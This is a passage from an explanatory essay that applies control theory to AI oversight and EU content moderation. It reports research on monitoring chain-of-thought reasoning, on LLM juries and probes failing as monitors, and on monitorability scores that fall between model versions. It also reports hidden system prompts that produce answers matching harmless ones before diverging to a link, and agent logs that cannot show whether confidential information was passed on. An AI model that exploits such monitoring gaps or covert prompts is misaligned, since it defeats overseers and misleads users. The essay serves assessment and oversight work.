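Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. They gave each model one of 100 hidden one-token prompts, followed by a visible sentence from a collection of film reviews, and let it write up to 100 tokens. The largest group of hidden prompts that produced identical text contained 35% of the prompts in GPT-2 and 20% in LLaMA-2-7B. When the hidden prompts were averages of ten tokens' numerical codes, which correspond to no readable text, the figures were 70% and 15%.

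A user can reduce this uncertainty by choosing what to type. The researchers searched for the input that best separates hidden prompts from one another, and tested this on GPT-2 with 1,000 hidden prompts. The largest group that remained indistinguishable contained about 1% of the prompts. The researchers could not eliminate this group, and left open whether a better search would.

They also constructed hidden prompts under which a model's answer began with exactly the same words as its answer under a harmless prompt, and then diverged. One such answer ended by sending the reader to a link. A user who had read only the first part would have had no reason for suspicion.

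The percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots, because both models are old and small, and real system prompts can run to thousands of words, which might make them easier or harder to tell apart than single tokens. The distinction between user and provider doesn't depend on the percentages, though. A company that writes the system prompt can see it and change it. The same chatbot may therefore be observable to the company and unobservable to its customers, so an assessment has to state whose view it concerns.

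*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access to a model's reasoning. The table adds who usually has each level.

| What a person can see | Who usually can | What may be missing or distorted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal activity | The provider, or anyone running a model with published parameters | Nothing, but it consists of numbers without labels |
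| The full written reasoning | The same people | Anything the model did not write down |
| A summary of the reasoning | Customers of some services | Doubts, abandoned attempts and corrections |
| The explanation in the answer | Every user | Anything left out to make the answer clearer, safer or more persuasive |

A bank that rents a model may get only the summary and the explanation, while the provider reads everything. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for instance, describes monitoring the complete record of GPT-6 Astra's internal use, including its reasoning. If the bank is the operator, the provider's access counts as the bank's measurement only if the provider passes on what it finds.

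### Knowing the state without knowing what will happen

Knowing the state of the heated room is useful because the room changes by a simple rule. An engineer who knows the temperatures of the air and walls can predict how warm the room will be in an hour. Anyone can read a language model's state, but knowing it is less useful because the rule by which it changes has billions of parameters. Liu and colleagues make the same point when they call the state "just a copy of the data".

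Someone who also has the parameters still can't know how the model will behave next month. They can compute the probability of every possible next token, but only for one text at a time. They would have to run the model on every text that users might send, and there are far too many ten-token prompts alone to do that. They also can't tell from the parameters which texts will lead to a bad answer. And because most chatbots choose tokens partly at random, a text that produced a good answer once can later produce a bad one.

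Some outcomes can't be measured from the text alone. If a medical chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, an operator who doesn't know the correct dose can read the whole recommendation and not notice the error. More complete access to the model would not show whether the dose is correct, so the operator needs a measurement from another source, such as a pharmacist or a reference book.

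### Written reasoning as a sensor

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An operator who reads these steps may notice a mistake or a bad intention that isn't visible in the answer. This works only if the steps contain the relevant information and the reader recognises it. Li and colleagues add that even a convincing chain of thought may lack mechanistic faithfulness, their term for reflecting the computation that produced the answer.

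In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind proposed two measures of a model's written reasoning. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it includes everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model grades both. The researchers checked that the grades fell when they deliberately damaged the reasoning, then found that several leading models scored highly on difficult tasks. They intended the measures for models under ordinary conditions, and say that developers also need tests with models that try to evade monitoring.

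A monitor with good coverage can still reach the wrong verdict. Li and colleagues had three models with published parameters look for security flaws in computer code, and used a jury of three OpenAI models to judge the results. The jury was given the code, the full reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and had to label each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the smallest of the three models, with 59 test cases, the jury agreed with human labels 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have agreed with them 53% of the time.

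The jury was mostly too lenient. Across all three models, it identified only 4 of the 34 analyses that people had judged incorrect. In one case, the model claimed that null characters, which mark the end of a text in memory, would make a program reserve too little space. This was wrong because all the functions involved stop at the same character. Two human reviewers rejected the claim, but the jury accepted it. When the researchers required quotations from the code as evidence, the jury became too strict and labelled almost nothing correct.

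People did better with the same information, though not very well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two human reviewers scored 0.56 for agreement with each other, and the jury scored about 0.15 for agreement with either of them. The test shows that an operator can have all the relevant text and still lack a working sensor, but it was small and covered one specialised task, and newer models might make better jurors.

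In their other experiment, the same researchers added hints to factual questions, suggesting that an authority favoured a particular answer. A monitor read the written reasoning and, in a small set of cases, correctly identified which answers had changed because of the hint. A simple rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the result does not show that the written reasoning was needed. A test of a new sensor should include a simpler one for comparison, as Mozilla did when it gave some volunteers a button that sent no feedback.

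### Scores for monitorability

Developers have begun to publish scores for how well monitors can read their models, but the definitions differ. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a score by Guan and colleagues that, in its basic form, multiplies the share of real cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 90% scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero. On some of the report's tests, Beam was about as monitorable as another model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

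In this procedure, testers first find problems on which a planted change, such as a hint, affects the model's behaviour. They then calculate the scores from a fresh set of answers, because reusing the answers that guided their choice would favour problems where the effect looked large by chance. Other assessors could adopt the same precaution.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a different score, which compares the monitor's findings with the effect of the planted hint. If a model passes 40% of attempts at a question without the hint and 70% with it, then at least 30 of every 70 successes with the hint, or 43%, are due to it. If the monitor attributes 30% of the successes to the hint, the score is 0.30 / 0.43, or 0.7. A monitor that attributed every success to the hint would get the maximum score of 1. An operator therefore needs to count false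 alarms separately, and can't compare this score directly with the score for Beam.

Scores can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. An operator who relies on written reasoning should therefore repeat the validation whenever the provider replaces the model, even if the new one behaves better overall.

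### Interpretability tools as sensors

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal activity directly, often with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise something from that activity. In the study of security flaws, Li and colleagues used probes to detect whether the reasoning contained certain steps, such as identifying a flaw or tracing how data moves through the program. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

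These scores might reflect only the text, because the researchers recorded the activity while the model reread its own reasoning. Classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. The probes' advantage over those classifiers was no greater on the model's own reasoning than on analyses another model had written. The probes added nothing measurable for an operator who already has the written reasoning. They also detected only whether a step was present, not whether it was right.

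To test whether the activity mattered, the researchers removed the part of it that the probe for identifying flaws relied on and let the model answer again. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed a part at random. The step of identifying flaws disappeared in 13 of the 27 cases where it had been present. These results are statistically borderline (p = 0.051 and 0.034), so they are modest evidence that the probe had found something the model uses. In the experiment with hints, seven methods failed to find a compact mechanism behind the changed answers, although one may exist that these methods can't detect.

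Internal measurements are more clearly useful before the text exists, as when Fan and colleagues predicted early whether steering would succeed. An operator who needs an early warning might accept a sensor as imperfect as theirs if someone has tested it on the outcome it is meant to predict.

### Logs and the software meaning of observability

Software engineers use "observability" more loosely than Kalman did. Envisioning's glossary entry *Observability* describes it as the degree to which people can infer a system's internal states and decisions from its outputs, logs and telemetry (data that a running system sends to its operators). Companies that advertise observability in this sense usually sell tools for collecting and searching such data.

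Kalman's observability is a yes-or-no property of a set of equations and a choice of measurements. If supply doesn't affect exposure, recording exposure every second instead of every week won't make supply observable. The ranking system, however, is observable from a single weekly number. People can apply the engineers' meaning without equations, and detailed logs often help them find faults. But an assessor can't judge from the amount of recorded data whether the data determine the fact that matters.

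This is also a legal problem, because a regulator may need to establish a fact that no entry in the log contains. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, July 2026), a technical report, examines AI agents, which are systems that choose and take actions themselves to carry out tasks. Suppose that one agent at a bank is allowed to read confidential documents about a takeover, and another is allowed to send messages to the bank's traders. The log shows that the first agent read a document at 10:00 and the second sent a message at 10:05. The law forbids passing the confidential information to the traders, but the log would look the same whether or not the message contained it.

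Two different histories produce the same record here, just as two different mixtures of adults and teenagers produce the same total. Janssen argues that a record can settle such a question only if it classifies the events in the legally relevant way, for example by marking the document as confidential and the traders as people who may not receive it. The record must also include the relation on which the answer depends, here whether the message drew on the document. Software that prevents anyone from altering the log afterwards does not ensure that the log contains either piece of information.

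Janssen's argument follows almost directly from the definitions. It covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, not statistical questions such as fairness. It sets only a minimum, since a record with both relations and legal classifications can still be false or incomplete. Whether ordinary logs usually lack these features is a factual question. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three groups of experts would try to answer the same questions, one group using a plain log, one a log with relations, and one a log with relations and legal classifications. Janssen has not yet reported results.

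Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Janssen argues that a plain log might satisfy part of that duty and still fail to show that the human oversight required by Article 14 was possible. The imaginary benefits office's log, for example, might show that the system suspended a claim on Monday, that a caseworker opened the file at 16:40 on Friday, and that the claimant was not paid. The caseworker had time to prevent the mistake if the payment run closed at 18:00, but not if it closed at noon. To tell these cases apart, the office would have to record the deadline for each payment and who had the authority to lift the suspension before that deadline.

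## Counting the operator's responses against the disturbances

A caseworker at the benefits office who opens a file before the deadline can lift the suspension or leave it in place. Those two responses are enough if the only question is whether the suspension was a mistake. But if somebody has stolen an honest claimant's identity and changed the bank details, lifting the suspension sends the money to the thief, and leaving it in place means the claimant still isn't paid. So an operator who can influence the outcome, and whose measurements reveal the fault, may still have no suitable response. Ashby's law of requisite variety gives the smallest number of responses that could be enough.

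### Ashby's game

Ashby derived the law from a game between two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator, who can both see the table below. D picks a row, then R sees the choice and picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is *a*.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

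R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Every row contains all three letters, so R could also always force b or c. But if R had to play the same column every time, D's three moves would produce all three outcomes.

In the second table, D has nine moves, but R still has three. The last column lists replies that leave as few different outcomes as possible.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ | Best reply |
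|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | f | k | γ, for k |
| 2 | k | e | f | α, for k |
| 3 | m | k | a | β, for k |
| 4 | b | b | b | any, for b |
| 5 | c | q | c | α, for c |
| 6 | h | h | m | α, for h |
| 7 | j | d | d | α, for j |
| 8 | a | p | j | γ, for j |
| 9 | l | n | h | γ, for h |

In each of the columns for R's three responses, no outcome appears twice. So if the response stays the same, any change in the disturbance changes the outcome. The simplest form of the law depends on this assumption. R chooses one response to each disturbance and wants as few different outcomes as possible. Each outcome appears at most once per column, so at most three times in all. R's choices select nine entries, one from each row, so at least 9/3, or 3, different outcomes must occur. In general, with r disturbances and c responses, there must be at least r/c different outcomes.

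In this table R can't reduce the outcomes to three. The fourth row contains only b, which appears nowhere else, and both letters in the fifth row appear only there. The fewest R can achieve is five, as in the last column (k, b, c, h and j). Regulation therefore requires enough responses, and those responses must also have the right effects.

Variety is often easier to handle as a logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes in bits, the law is

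V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

### Buffering

Many systems break the assumption that no outcome repeats within a column. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects a guest but doesn't know which of three it will be. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can satisfy any of them by serving sherry to either man or gin to Mrs B. Two responses deal with three disturbances and leave a single outcome, a satisfied guest, although 3/2 would imply at least two. The law doesn't apply here because "satisfied" appears twice in the sherry column.

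To cover such cases, Ashby let each outcome appear up to k times in a column. It can then appear at most k × c times in the whole table, so at least r/(k × c) outcomes remain. In logarithms, with K for log k, this becomes

V_O ≥ V_D − K − V_R.

K measures buffering, the part of the disturbances' variety that the system absorbs without any response. An assessor can estimate it by keeping the response fixed, varying the disturbances, and counting how many lead to the same outcome.

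People often quote the law as requiring a regulator to have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn reject this version because it leaves out K. Their counterexample is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons. It has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, but it copes with many kinds of danger and opportunity.

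The popular version also leaves out the size of the acceptable set. An operator who can accept several outcomes needs fewer responses than one who can accept only one. The minimum number of responses is the number of disturbances divided by k and by the number of acceptable outcomes.

### Responses that do not follow the disturbance

Counting gives a rare disturbance the same weight as a common one. Ashby therefore also proved the law for entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty, which accounts for how often each possibility occurs. The entropy of N equally likely possibilities is log N, and it is lower if some are more likely than others.

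Let H(D), H(R) and H(O) be the entropies of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes. Let H_D(R) be the uncertainty about the response that remains once we know the disturbance. Then

H(O) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) − H(R) − K.

The proof takes three steps:

- We can add up the total uncertainty about the disturbance and the response in either order, so H(D) + H_D(R) = H(R) + H_R(D).
- With the response fixed, the system absorbs at most K bits of the disturbances' variety, so H_R(O) ≥ H_R(D) − K.
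- Knowing the response cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain, so H(O) ≥ H_R(O).

Combining the three gives the formula. The term H_D(R) matters because an operator's responses can vary widely without being related to the disturbances. If a regulator picks its responses at random, H(R) is large, but H_D(R) is equally large, so the two cancel and the outcomes vary as much as they would under a fixed response. The difference H(R) − H_D(R) measures how much information the responses carry about the disturbances, and only this part can reduce the variety of the outcomes.

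### A review desk

The following example uses invented numbers. A company's review desk checks doubtful answers from its customer-service bot before they go out. The answers can have 64 equally common kinds of fault, and a reviewer can send the answer, block it, send a standard correction or call a specialist. At first we assume there is no buffering.

| Situation | Calculation in bits | Least variety of outcomes |
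|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recognise every fault and use four responses | 6 − 2 = 4 | 16 |
| Reviewers can tell only two classes of fault apart | 6 − 1 = 5 | 32 |
| Reviewers recognise every fault but pick at random between two responses to it | 6 + 1 − 2 = 5 | Equivalent to 32 equally likely outcomes |
| As in the first row, but the system absorbs differences within groups of 8 faults | 6 − 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 |

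In the second row, the reviewers might be able to tell only whether a fault is urgent, so they have to treat all urgent faults alike and all the others alike. At least 32 faults therefore get the same response, and they all end differently. The desk still has four buttons, but two are of no use until the reviewers can tell more faults apart.

The third row is for a desk that uses all four responses equally often. A manager who looked only at the log would see a full range of responses, as in the first row. But each fault gets one of two responses by chance, perhaps depending on who is on duty, and this inconsistency reduces the desk's control as much as losing half the responses would.

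In the last row, the 64 faults form eight groups, and within a group the same response always leads to the same outcome. For example, eight kinds of wrong delivery date might all end well if the bot sends the correct date. With four responses, the desk can reduce the outcomes to two if it chooses the right one for each group, but there could still be eight outcomes if it chooses badly.

The second row illustrates a broader result that a regulator can't remove more variety than it can carry as a channel of communication. In an exercise Ashby set, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. That gives him 576,000 bits a day against the enemy's ten million, so he cannot regulate completely. Even with perfect intelligence,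 he can dictate only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. Dictation is the narrowest part of the channel and sets the limit, so faster signallers would not help.

### What to include in the count

The law limits how many different outcomes occur, but not how bad they are. The review desk's 16 outcomes might be delays of one to 16 minutes, all of which customers would tolerate, while the two outcomes in the last row might be a correct answer and a dangerous one. A desk could even hold the outcome constant by blocking every answer, but then no customer would get an answer. The assessor therefore has to check which of the remaining outcomes are in the acceptable set.

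The number of outcomes also depends on how finely they are described. If the company cares only whether a delay is under twenty minutes, the sixteen delays become one outcome. Each column of the table then contains repeats, so K is larger. Berrisford (2019, *Ashby's law of requisite variety*) makes a similar point about disturbances, using a thermostat that can only switch a heater on or off. Its scale may have 100 marks in Celsius and more in Fahrenheit, but the thermostat needs to distinguish only two states, above and below the set temperature. An assessor should decide what counts as a different outcome before counting, and keep that definition throughout.

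Only disturbances that would change the outcome matter. The difficulty of regulating a system comes from the variety of these disturbances, and Ashby warned against blaming the system's size. Large systems tend to face more disturbances because each extra part may start in an unknown state or be open to outside influences. A model's billions of parameters, however, stay the same between updates, so they help determine the letters in the table but add no rows. A large number of parameters is therefore not evidence that the operator has too few responses. But if the vendor may replace the model without notice, the operator should count the possible versions among the disturbances, as Ashby did with unknown starting states.

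An analyst can also easily count too many disturbances. Six yes-or-no features of a fault give 64 combinations, but if three of the features always occur together, only 16 combinations can happen. Four responses might then reduce the outcomes to 4, instead of the 16 expected from counting all 64 combinations. Ashby called such regularities constraints. He thought that if a regulator faces too much variety and its capacity can't be increased, the only options are to find a constraint or accept a lower standard of regulation.

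### One lever, used repeatedly

A linear system with a hundred quantities can pass the rank test with a single lever, which means the operator can bring it to any state. This is consistent with the law of requisite variety because one lever can provide many different responses. In Kalman's equations, a lever can take any value on a continuous scale, so it has unlimited possible settings. The operator can also move it more than once, so even a lever with only four settings, set once a week, allows 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, different sequences over three weeks.

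Suppose one of 64 possible disturbances hits a system and the operator has three weeks to correct it. Each disturbance can then have its own sequence of lever settings, so the law of requisite variety allows all 64 to end in the same outcome. Whether the sequences produce that outcome depends on the system. For linear systems, the rank test and the Gramian help determine whether they can.

The extra weeks don't help if a new disturbance arrives every week. There are then 64³, or 262,144, possible sequences of disturbances over three weeks, but the operator still has only 64 sequences of settings. At least 4,096 sequences of outcomes remain. This is 16³, or 16 outcomes a week, the same as if the operator had dealt with each week separately.

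A regulator doesn't need more kinds of response to handle a longer series of the same disturbances. Ashby considered a water-bath that at any time may be exposed to a cold draught, warm sunshine or a cold object. Over 400 such events there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, and perfect regulation needs as many sequences of responses. A simple machine can produce them all with only three responses, by giving the right one to each event as it comes.

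Controllability therefore concerns whether an operator can reach a state from a given start with no further disturbance, whereas requisite variety concerns whether the operator can hold an outcome while disturbances keep arriving. A system can be controllable even if the operator cannot hold the outcome. In the ranking system, the two-week rule removes any single surge if the operator knows the supply of creators and the lever has no limits. But suppose each week randomly brings either no surge or one of 10 units. Under the same rule, exposure equals this week's surge minus 0.9 times last week's, so it keeps jumping between −9, 0, 1 and 10.

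The problem is that the operator discovers each surge only after it has raised exposure. Too little variety can't be the cause, because the lever has unlimited settings. In Ashby's game, R sees D's move and answers it before the outcome occurs, but many operators don't have that advantage.

### Totals and individual cases

A ranking weight changes the exposure of thousands of posts at once, while a moderator decides about one post at a time. The simple form of the law of requisite variety counts the weight's settings and the moderator's options in the same way, although they are useful for different things. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) extends the law to account for this difference.

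They divide a system into components and pair each one with the conditions to which it must respond. The system matches its environment if each component has a different state for each of any two conditions that require different responses from it. They then calculate the variety, which they call complexity, of the system and the environment at different scales. At scale 1, this is the entropy of all the components together. For scale 2, they split the components into two groups and take the information the groups share, meaning how much one group's state reveals about the other's. For each further scale, they split one of the groups again and take the information shared by its two parts.

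Their theorem is that a system that matches its environment has at least as much complexity as the environment at every scale. This holds however one splits the components, provided one splits the environment the same way. Their example of two heated rooms shows how a system can fail. Each room is equally likely to need heat or not.

| | Complexity at scale 1 | Complexity at scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
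| Rooms that need heat independently | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Rooms that always need heat together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two heaters that go on and off independently | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Two heaters on one switch | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Two heaters on one switch can't match rooms with independent needs, because they have too little complexity at scale 1. Heaters that vary independently can't match rooms that always need heat together, because they have too little complexity at scale 2. Ashby's original law would not reveal the second failure, because the heaters have more variety overall than the rooms. The calculation describes how the heaters behave, not what causes that behavior. For example, two separate thermostats work well in rooms that cool together, because each responds to its own room and so they switch on together.

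Every row of the table adds up to 2 bits. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove that the complexities at all scales add up to the sum of the components' individual entropies, so components that act together are less free to vary separately. For example, suppose a platform can show or hide each of 1,000 posts. A single switch for all of them provides 1 bit at every scale from 1 to 1,000. Separate, unrelated decisions provide 1,000 bits at scale 1 and none at larger scales.

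If each post needs its own decision, the switch is 999 bits short at scale 1. But an operator who cares only about the total exposure of all the posts doesn't need those bits, because the total doesn't depend on which posts contribute to it. A single ranking weight with enough settings can hold the total where the operator wants it. However many settings it has, though, it can't hide a harmful post and leave a harmless one of the same type alone. The same mismatch can occur in government. An education policy set entirely at national level won't suit towns with different needs. If each town sets its own rules, the towns can't effectively regulate a company that operates in all of them.

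*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) adds that systems can often deflect small-scale impacts without responding to them, as a surface does with raindrops, but have to respond to large-scale ones. It criticises Ashby's law for ignoring the difference. The criticism is only partly fair, because the buffering term K covers whatever the system absorbs. But K is a single number and doesn't help an assessor predict which disturbances the system will absorb.

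Like the original law, the multi-scale version can show that a system cannot match its environment, but not that it does. A platform might have enough complexity at every scale and still hide the wrong posts.

### Is the law a tautology?

Dewhurst (1991) argued in *The Status of Requisite Variety* that the law is "a limited tautology" and not generally applicable. He added that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore many phenomena that contradict it, and may miss other ways to design an effective controller.

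Ashby had already accepted much of the first point. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and that no new device could overthrow it, because it is about how one can fill in a table. He compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. He also called it trite in simple cases and expected it to be useful mainly in systems too complicated for intuition.

Something that is true by definition can still be useful. Arithmetic can show that money is missing from a shop's till, even though no shop's accounts could refute arithmetic. Similarly, the law of requisite variety combines facts that somebody has to observe: how many disturbances occur, how many the operator can tell apart, and how many the system absorbs. The claim that a particular review desk leaves at least 16 outcomes would be false if the desk's system absorbed some of the faults, so it is not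 a tautology.

Dewhurst's warning does apply to anyone who assumes without checking that there is no buffering. They would conclude that the bacterium cannot survive, and might hire more reviewers when a sturdier product would be enough. It is just as easy to make the law unfalsifiable by explaining every failure as a lack of variety and every success as unnoticed buffering. The assessor can avoid this by estimating K before looking at how well the operator has done.

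### Organisations

Writers on management often apply the law to whole companies or countries, but Berrisford considers many of these applications "more art than science". One can describe a large business with thousands of variables, so its total variety has no definite value. Managers seldom have sole control of the variables they care about, just as a child's teachers share control with the parents. Employees are only loosely tied to the company, since they have their own goals and belong to other groups.

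These are good reasons to distrust a claim like "a management team needs as much variety as its company". They are weaker objections to a count for one named operator, one outcome and a list of disturbances, which is what an assessment sheet provides. An assessor can treat the actions of other controllers as further disturbances. The table can't so easily represent an opponent who adapts. In Ashby's game D moves first, but spammers see what a platform blocks and then change their wording, so last year's list of disturbances may be too short this year.

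Views also differ on whether an operator should have as many responses as possible. Principia Cybernetica Web recommends maximising variety, because the possible disturbances are unlimited. Berrisford replies that the law of requisite variety doesn't imply this. He imagines a government that records whether each citizen is rich or poor and communist or capitalist, but acts only on rich communists. It records four categories but needs only two, rich communists and everyone else. Berrisford is right about the law, since by the entropy formula only responses that vary with the disturbances reduce the variety of the outcomes. Spare responses can still be useful if new disturbances arise and staff know when to use them.

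### Content moderation in the EU

Content moderation is one of the few areas where large operators have to publish figures about their responses. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report twice a year on what they remove, how accurate their automated moderation is, and their moderation teams' qualifications and language skills (European Commission, *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*). The first reports in a common format came out in February 2026, and many platforms published their next ones in August.

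In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed to the platforms against 165 million moderation decisions, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Among more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*.

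The number of decisions does not measure variety. A platform that removes a million copies of one advertisement has made a million decisions, but it has dealt with one kind of disturbance and used one response. The European Commission points out that the common format lets people compare how many decisions different platforms make about, for example, scams or the protection of minors. But a platform that makes more decisions about scams may have better detection or just more scams.

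Reversals are more informative, because the same post got two different responses. If nothing about the case had changed in between, the response didn't depend on the post alone, and H_D(R) was above zero. But some users will have supplied new information with their appeal, and then a different response may be right. The 30% also applies only to appealed decisions. It is not an error rate for all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and few will appeal when the platform leaves up a harmful post it should have removed.

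Accuracy figures for automated moderation can also mislead. Ashby repeats a calculation of Shannon's about a channel that carries equal numbers of 0s and 1s and gets 1% of them wrong. Each symbol carries 1 bit, of which 0.919 bits get through. If someone cut the wire and the receiver guessed each symbol by tossing a coin, half the symbols would still be right, but no information would get through. In moderation, posts that break the rules are rarely as common as posts that don't. If one post in a hundred breaks the rules, software that approves everything is right 99% of the time, but its responses carry no information about the posts. An assessor therefore needs separate error rates for posts that break the rules and posts that don't.

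A platform can still control its moderation when software makes a large share of the decisions. If the system boundary includes the software, the software's responses count as the platform's own. An assessor could test whether the platform controls them in Ashby's sense by asking it to change a rule and checking whether the automated decisions change to match. Platforms write most of these rules themselves. The European Commission reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced a platform's own terms and conditions. The platform therefore largely decides which posts count as different and which outcomes are acceptable, and an outsider who cares about other harms has to list them separately.

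Counting a platform's human moderators can sometimes prove that there are too few of them. In an invented example, 1,000 moderators each decide 400 cases a day, and the platform's software passes them 2 million difficult posts a day. They can decide only 400,000, so four fifths of the difficult posts get no individual decision, however the queue is organised. Even if the moderators could decide 3 million, that would not prove that they could handle the posts adequately, because they might all have the same two options, neither of which suits the case.

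The same calculation applies to each language. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove that if a system matches its environment, every part of the system also matches the corresponding part of the environment. Spare capacity in one part therefore can't make up for a shortage in another unless the platform can move it there. If ten of the 1,000 moderators read Latvian, they can decide 4,000 posts a day. If 6,000 difficult posts a day are in Latvian, 2,000 get no decision, even when the English moderators have nothing to do. Good machine translation might let the English moderators help, so an assessor who finds a gap in the language figures should first ask whether moderators work only in the languages they read.

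## Checking whether correction comes in time and rests on a sound model

A platform can have enough Latvian moderators and still fail if they don't remove a false report about a polling station until two days after the vote. A correction has to arrive in time, and whoever makes it has to be right about what it will do. The two conditions are connected because an operator who knows the system well can cope with a longer delay.

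### How delay can make correction harmful

Suppose for now that the lever in the ranking system has no limits. Each week the operator sets it to minus the measured exposure, u = −x1, without estimating the supply of creators. Next week's exposure is then −0.5 x1 + 0.4 x2, and the growth factors change from 1.1 and 0.3 to about 0.98 and −0.58. Both lie between −1 and 1, so any excess dies out, although the slower part takes about 36 weeks to halve.

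If the exposure figure takes a week or two to compile, the operator responds to an old reading. The table shows exposure after a 10-unit surge. In the last column, the operator moves the lever by only 0.8 units for each unit of measured exposure.

| Week | No delay | One week's delay | Two weeks' delay | Two weeks' delay, weaker response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | −1.4 | −6.5 | −6.5 | −4.5 |
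| 8 | 0.6 | −2.7 | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| 11 | 0.4 | −2.2 | −9.9 | −3.7 |
| 15 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 10.2 | 3.9 |
| 18 | 0.4 | 2.4 | −11.0 | −2.1 |

With one week's delay, exposure swings above and below normal, but the swings shrink by about 4% a week, whereas with two weeks' delay they grow by about 2.5% a week. The operator sets the lever to −10 in week 2, when exposure has already fallen to 3.7, which drives exposure far below normal. By the time the operator learns of the shortfall and pushes exposure back up, it is already recovering, so it goes too high.

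In control theory, the gain is the size of the response to each unit of measurement. Lowering it from 1 to 0.8 makes the swings die out again, but a gain below 0.7 is too weak to stop the growth. With no delay, gains from 0.7 to about 1.44 work. The upper limit falls to 1.08 with one week's delay, 0.93 with two and 0.83 with four, so the longer the delay, the more precisely the operator has to choose the gain.

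An operator who knows the system's equations can estimate current exposure from the old readings and the lever settings since then, and respond to the estimate instead. The estimate leaves out any disturbance that arrived after the last reading, but using it keeps the operator from correcting the same excess twice.

When the lever can move only one unit either way, as before, delay can make recovery impossible. The lever can stop the growth of x1 + 2 x2 only while that combination is no higher than 10. The combination takes about seven weeks to reach that level after a surge of 5 units, and about one week after a surge of 9. In that time somebody has to compile the figure, notice the problem, decide what to do and move the lever. An assessor can add up how long these steps took in past incidents and compare the total with the time available. Chin and colleagues list late measurements and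 mistimed actions among the ways a control loop fails.

Some delay is unavoidable if the operator waits for the outcome to go wrong. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, call this error-controlled regulation. They say that it always leaves some variation in the outcome, and contrast it with responding to the cause. A cow generates more heat when its blood cools, but if ice-cold air blows past it, nerves in its skin sense the cold first, so its blood temperature rises without falling beforehand. The reflex that responds to cooling blood is only a backup. A platform could similarly respond to a rise in uploads of sensational items before they reach users, and keep the exposure figure as its backup.

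### How much information feedback needs

Feedback can also fail because it carries too little information. Suppose the operator knows only that the growing combination lies in a range 10 units wide. A week later the range is 11 units wide, because the system multiplies every value in it by 1.1. The lever can shift the range but can't narrow it. A yes-or-no answer about whether the combination is in the upper half of the range provides one bit and halves the range. To stop the range from widening, the operator therefore needs log₂ 1.1 (about 0.14) bits a week, or roughly one yes-or-no answer every seven weeks.

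The data-rate theorem extends this to linear systems with several growing parts. If R is the number of bits that reach the controller in each time step and λ stands for a growth factor, then stabilising the system requires

R > sum of log₂ |λ| over all growth factors with |λ| > 1.

A fault that doubles every hour thus needs more than 1 bit an hour, and parts that die out by themselves need none. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with the result for systems whose disturbances have a maximum size. Nair and Evans showed that the same limit applies when disturbances can be any size, if the aim is to keep the average squared deviation from growing without bound.

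The theorem guarantees only that the deviation stays bounded, and the bound can be far outside the acceptable set. Suppose unseen disturbances can shift the combination by half a unit either way each week. An operator who gets one answer every seven weeks, just above the minimum rate, ends up knowing the combination only to within about 93 units either way, compared with about 0.6 units for one answer a week.

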